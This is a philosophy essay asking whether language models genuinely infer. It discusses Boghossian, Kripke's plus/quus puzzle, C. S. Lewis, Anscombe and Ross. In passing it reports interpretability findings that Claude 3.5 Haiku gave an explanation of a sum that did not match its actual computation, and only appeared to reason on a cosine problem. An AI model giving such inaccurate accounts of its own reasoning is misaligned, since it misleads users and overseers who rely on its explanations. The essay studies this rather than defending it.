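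The condition would also explain why a mathematician should be troubled to hear that her conclusion is only very probable given her premises, while a scientist needn't be. The difference seems to lie in how each takes the premises to support the conclusion. And the condition would explain why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but an ordinary person can't see that without the long proof in between.

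In a later essay, *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019), Boghossian adds that we hold people responsible for reasoning badly, but not for associations that pop into their heads. He imagines a creature wired to go from the axioms to Fermat's theorem in one step. It would always be right, but he doesn't think it would be inferring. A sceptic about networks could likewise deny that a model infers at any step of a proof, however small, if training had merely wired the steps in.

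It is hard to say what taking is. If it is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it looks like the extra premise that didn't help Achilles. Such a belief also seems too sophisticated for children. Boghossian describes Luke, who is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle against a tree. Luke thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, though he may have no concept of a premise.

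Perhaps taking premises to support a conclusion is only being ready to give them as one's reasons when asked. Boghossian answers that what people would say afterwards may be good evidence of their reasons, but can't be what makes those their reasons. An example from Claude 3.5 Haiku supports him, since the model's explanation of a sum included carrying a 1, which had played no part in its answer.

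Boghossian is most attracted to the idea that a reasoner follows a rule, but this leads to another regress. Someone who follows the rule of answering at once any email that calls for an answer has to recognise that a particular email calls for one and conclude that she must reply now, which is an inference. So following a rule requires inference, which was itself supposed to consist in following a rule. He also argues that the rule cannot simply be a disposition to behave in a certain way, because the rule is meant to explain why she has the disposition.

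He ends by treating rule-following as something we can't analyse, and speculates that reasoning may be as hard to fit into a scientific view of the world as consciousness is. This is a large conclusion to rest on a condition that nobody has explained, and it gives other philosophers a motive to look for an account of inference that doesn't require that condition.

### Inference without taking

Crispin Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's paper, thought the condition should be dropped. McHugh and Way (2016) argue against it in detail in *Against the Taking Condition*. If a detective infers from the butler's fingerprints on the weapon that the butler did it, the simplest version of the condition requires the detective to rationally believe that the fingerprints support this conclusion. But that belief seems to result from another inference, which would require another such belief.

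McHugh and Way also reject one of the main arguments for the condition. It would be odd to infer from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence of anything. Boghossian can explain this by saying that such a person both takes the horoscope to support the conclusion and denies that it does. McHugh and Way reply that making the inference while holding that judgment is irrational in itself. It is just as odd to believe something while thinking there is no reason to believe it, but nobody concludes that every belief comes with a second belief that there is a reason for it, since the second would then need a third.

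McHugh and Way do allow that a reasoner may have to *treat* the premises as support, which is different from representing them as support. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* weakens this requirement further, since treating premises as support may just be inferring the conclusion from them.

An account of inference without taking must still explain why the depressive isn't inferring. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that a basic inference is a transition guided by a rule built into the thinker's mental architecture. The rule depends on the structure of the thoughts and not their subject, so it works the same way for thoughts about chairs and thoughts about couches. The depressive's habit doesn't follow such a rule, since it connects only fun with suffering. On this account a mechanism can infer, and the circuit for syllogisms that researchers found in language models is at least the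 right sort of thing to look for when asking whether those models do.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner requires even less for inference. He describes lions that normally leave giraffes alone, because a kick can kill them, but have learned to attack when a giraffe is stuck in sand. Buckner counts the flexible judgement that a new situation resembles earlier ones as a simple inference, and he sees no sharp line between inference and association.

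Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, do distinguish reasoning from association, and they classify what language models do as association. Their test is what can change a transition from one thought to another. Someone who got sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, will feel queasy at the smell. Learning that somebody had poisoned the fish won't stop the queasiness, even though it shows that the lutefisk itself wasn't to blame. Extinction, which means meeting the smell many times without getting sick, can stop it, and so can counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite feeling to the smell. If only these methods can change a transition, and arguments can't, it is probably an association.

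Gottlieb and colleagues think that training a model resembles these methods. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after training on enough text in which "sleep" appears without "furiously", which is extinction. When human raters give low scores to rude answers, that is counterconditioning. They conclude that if models think at all, they probably only associate, which is a weaker claim than that models don't think. The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang had argued that a thinker must be largely rational and that models would not be. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that even a bad inference is an inference.

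The obvious objection is that people can also change a model's answer by talking to it. If someone tells a model that the timetable it used is for Sundays, it will normally withdraw its conclusion about the last train. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that chatting is hard to classify, but deny that it is rational persuasion. Their conclusion depends heavily on this denial, because an answer that changes when someone supplies a relevant fact is very unlike the queasiness. Such a conversation leaves the model's weights as they were, but telling a woman about the Sunday timetable also leaves her general habits of inference as they were and changes only the conclusion they lead her to.

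### The argument from reason

An older argument denies that any mechanism, including the brain, could hold a belief for reasons. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, gave the best-known version in *Miracles* (1947). In his example, a man thinks a dog is dangerous only because it is black and a black dog bit him when he was a child. Once we know this, we stop treating his belief as a sign that the dog is dangerous. Lewis argued that if nature is all there is, every belief results from causes that have nothing to do with reason, such as the movements of atoms. He concluded that we should then discount every belief in the same way, including the belief that nature is all there is.

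The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at an Oxford debating club in 1948, pointing out that he had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. We distrust the man's fear because we know that such fears often produce false beliefs. Brain activity is non-rational, in that atoms don't reason, but we have no similar evidence that brain activity as such tends to produce false beliefs.

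Her more important point was that "Why do you believe that?" can be a question about what caused the belief or about its grounds. An explanation is complete only as an answer to a particular question, so a complete account of the causes can leave out the grounds. Whether the grounds are good depends on whether the conclusion follows from them, which we can check without knowing anything about the believer's brain.

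Lewis rewrote the chapter for a 1960 edition, and Anscombe later said that the new version did more justice to the difficulty of the question. In it he separated two meanings of "because". The word gives a cause in "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday", but evidence in "Grandfather must be ill because he hasn't got up yet", since staying in bed didn't make him ill. Lewis argued that the two can't be entirely separate when someone reasons. People often overlook good grounds, so grounds can't produce a belief just by existing. They do so only when someone *sees* that they are grounds. This is very close to Boghossian's taking condition.

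In *C. S. Lewis's Dangerous Idea* (2003), the philosopher Victor Reppert developed the revised argument into several arguments. One is that when an argument persuades someone, the content of its premises must affect what the person goes on to believe. Physical laws involve properties such as mass and charge, not logical relations, so on a purely physical account the content seems to have no effect. This argument is closely related to Kim's exclusion argument, and many of the same replies are available, but Reppert uses it against physicalism rather than in favour of reduction.

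Anscombe's distinction doesn't fully answer this version of the argument, which is entirely about causes. But the experiment on Dallas and Austin makes the argument's main assumption doubtful. An engineer could describe everything Claude 3.5 Haiku did as multiplying and adding numbers, without mentioning Texas, yet its answer changed when researchers replaced Texas with California. The information affected the answer through the arithmetic, so the two were not competing causes. A system's answer can therefore have a complete non-rational explanation and still depend on relevant information. Lewis could still say that nothing in the network saw that the information was relevant.

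Vincent Carchidi applies a related idea to language models in an essay for *Philosophy Now* (2025). According to the blogger wayfarer's summary in *What does it Mean to Reason?*, Carchidi starts from Descartes and Chomsky and argues that a speaker's surroundings elicit what the speaker says but don't cause it. On this view, human speech is neither a reflex nor random but belongs to a "space of reasons", whereas a model's input and algorithm determine its output. But what a friend says on seeing an old photograph can be hard to predict and still have causes, as the weather does. If Anscombe is right, it can also have both reasons and causes. The contrast with models requires evidence that human speech is free of causes in a way that model output isn't, and the creativity of ordinary conversation doesn't provide it.

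### Plus, quus and a pocket calculator

A different argument starts from arithmetic. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now has to add 68 and 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
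- x quus y = 5 otherwise

If so, she should have answered 5. All her past sums fit quus as well as they fit addition. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus rather than quus.

The same problem arises for machines. Suppose a calculator accepts numbers of up to eight digits and does one sum every second over its twenty-year life. That is about 630 million sums, but there are about 10¹⁶ possible pairs, so fewer than one pair in ten million ever comes up. Suppose nobody ever enters 31,415,926 + 27,182,818. We can define a function that is the same as addition except that it gives 5 for this pair. Every answer the calculator ever displays fits both addition and this function.

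The calculator *would* have displayed 58,598,744 if somebody had entered the pair, because of how its circuits work, and that rules out this particular function. But another function agrees with addition on every pair the calculator can handle and gives 5 whenever either number has more than eight digits. The circuits don't rule it out, because no one can enter such numbers. We could imagine a larger calculator that continues in the same way, but there are many ways to extend a circuit, and to pick the one that counts as "the same way" we already have to know that the machine is adding.

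Mistakes raise a similar difficulty. If the calculator displays a wrong answer because its battery is low, someone could equally say that it is correctly computing a function that depends on the battery. Kripke noted that we settle such questions by looking to what the designer intended, which isn't a fact about the machine alone.

In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), the philosopher James Ross turned this problem into an argument that thinking is not entirely physical:

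1. No physical process carries out one definite function, because other functions always fit it equally well.
2. When people add, or draw a conclusion by a rule of logic, they carry out one definite function.
3. So adding and drawing conclusions are not wholly physical processes.

If Ross is right, a calculator only simulates addition and a network only simulates reasoning, however many correct answers they give. His argument goes further than Searle's Chinese room argument, since Searle accepted that the brain is a machine that thinks.

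### Replies to the indeterminacy argument

Kripke's own example is a person, which is awkward for Ross's argument. That person, like the calculator, has done only finitely many sums. Her brain is finite too, and so are her dispositions, since some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. If these limits make it indefinite what the calculator computes, they seem to make it indefinite what she means, and then people and machines are in the same position.

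Ross answers that we can't seriously deny that people really add. If nobody ever carried out a definite rule of logic, nobody has ever reasoned validly, including anyone who argues against him. This is a strong reason to want the second premise to be true, but it doesn't explain how an immaterial thought can cover infinitely many cases when a physical process can't. Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning addition by "plus" is a mental state unlike any other, and found it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could apply to infinitely many sums. That remains mysterious even if the state is immaterial.

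Other replies look for a fact that favours plus over quus, for people and machines alike, and one candidate is history. A heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped our ancestors survive. Perhaps a mental state likewise means whatever it developed to track. A network's training could play the part of evolution, and Goldstein and Levinstein apply this and other theories of representation to language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Goldstein and Levinstein find that models plausibly have representations on several of these theories, though it remains unclear whether these amount to beliefs. But history is finite too. A function that departs from addition only for numbers that never came up would have earned the same rewards, so history alone cannot favour plus over quus.

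Kripke himself suggests that correction by other people settles what a speaker means. A teacher will tell a child who answers 5 to 68 + 57 that this is wrong, and on Kripke's account a speaker means plus by belonging to a community that keeps checking such answers. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that this favours people over language models. A speaker remains answerable to an ongoing practice, whereas a model under test faces only a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. That is true of the test, but outside it human raters correct models during training, proof checkers reject their faulty steps, and users complain about their mistakes. If correction is what gives a person's words a definite meaning, models seem to have at least some of what is needed.

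Barman and colleagues also report that the problem arises in practice. Models that were almost perfect at adding numbers of the lengths used in training became much less accurate on longer ones. The researchers tried six published remedies. Many let the models add longer numbers, but none removed the sudden drop in accuracy. A small, constant error rate can also make accuracy collapse, as in the work on the Tower of Hanoi, but a drop that begins just past the training lengths suggests that these models had learned something narrower than addition.

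This is useful evidence, but about a different question from Kripke's. His sceptic would raise the same doubt about a model that never failed, because its successes would still be finite in number. Barman and colleagues accept that more of the usual tests can't settle the matter, and propose checking whether a model can turn a word problem into a general formula and apply it to new numbers. This would be a better test of whether a model generalises, but by their own reasoning, passing it would only add to a finite number of successes.

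The reply that seems most promising appeals to simplicity. Describing quus requires describing addition and then stating an exception, so addition is the simpler interpretation of the same sums. Kripke objected that simplicity helps us choose between two accounts of a fact, whereas the sceptic denies that there is a fact at all. The philosopher David Lewis answered in 1983 that simplicity, or what he called naturalness, can be part of what *makes* one interpretation correct. On his view, some ways of grouping things are less arbitrary than others, and a word means the most natural thing that fits how people use it. Naturalness itself still needs a good deal of explanation, but if this reply works for people, it also works for calculators and networks, and Ross's first premise is false.

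*Machines of Meaning* (2024) attributes the puzzle to confusing a formal model of language with language itself, and holds that the norms for using a word come from its meaning, not the reverse. This may describe how we talk about mistakes, but it assumes the meaning that the sceptic asked about.

### Reliability and insight

The success of neural networks counts strongly against a claim that often accompanies these arguments, that blind physical causes could not reliably lead to conclusions that follow from their premises. Reppert thinks physicalism can't explain the reliability of human reasoning, among other things. Calculators already reliably reached valid conclusions in a narrow field, using rules that people had given them. The machine-checked proofs of late 2026 go much further, since a single invalid step would have made the checker reject them. Even if the models became reliable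 by learning from human reasoners, they are still physical processes that reliably reach valid conclusions.

C. S. Lewis anticipated something like this in his revised chapter. He allowed that natural selection could make a creature's responses more and more useful, but denied that this would ever turn them into knowledge, just as better eyesight is still not knowledge of light. By this standard, even a network that proved every provable theorem would have only useful responses, not knowledge.

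*Language and Thought* takes the opposite view, that once we see that models aren't parroting their training data, it "needs little argument" that they perform inference. Part of this disagreement is about the word "inference". Boghossian doesn't mind if psychologists use it for the automatic processing in the visual system, as long as nobody confuses that with the kind of inference people are responsible for.

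But the dispute is not entirely verbal, because responding to reasons should make some difference to what a reasoner does. If we point out to the depressive that his having fun is no evidence of suffering, his gloomy thought will still come back the next time he has fun. A person who had inferred it would have a reason to give it up. So one test is whether a system gives up its conclusions in response to good objections but not bad ones. In this modest sense, Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to reasons on the question about Dallas and only appeared to on the cosine problem. Researchers could tell the two apart by examining the model's internal workings.

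Boghossian would want more than this, but his own account makes it hard to say that networks lack it. He accepts that people don't notice any act of taking in quick inferences like the one about the rain, and he compares them to someone who once learned the rules for operating a phone and now follows them without thinking. If taking can be tacit and unfelt, we can't confirm by introspection that people do it, and it isn't obvious that networks don't. He can appeal to responsibility, since nobody blames a model for a bad argument in the way they blame a colleague. But we also excuse young children like Luke, who was reasoning.

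Another suggestion is that reasons must matter to the reasoner. Ishita (2026), in *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction*, argues that a bacterium that mistakes poison for food may die, whereas an error does a language model no harm, so models have no stake in being right. Ishita thinks this may explain why they generalise badly. Some of the evidence that they generalise badly is out of date, because it includes poor results on the ARC-AGI puzzles, where models have since improved enormously. Having a stake may well be part of *caring* whether a conclusion is true, but it doesn't explain what makes a conclusion follow from its premises. A bacterium can die from a mistake and still can't do logic, and someone can work out a chess problem correctly without caring about the result.

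The proofs also do little to settle whether models mean anything by what they write. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the claim in its title against the replies that models can borrow meaning from human speakers and that the relations between a model's concepts are enough to give its outputs meaning. But it allows that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from what models write. A mathematician can therefore learn from a model's proof that a theorem is true without first deciding whether the model meant anything by it.

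Ross could add that a proof checker doesn't fix the meaning of a proof either. It only checks that some symbols follow from others under given rules. The theorem is about the zeta function because people wrote the definitions and read them that way, which is why experts had to vet the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before a computer-checked proof of it could count. A program could help by testing the definitions on known cases, but a sceptic would say that any number of cases leaves other interpretations open. The experts also checked only finitely many things, though, so their reading is open to the same doubt unless Ross is right that human thought is definite in a way nothing physical can be.
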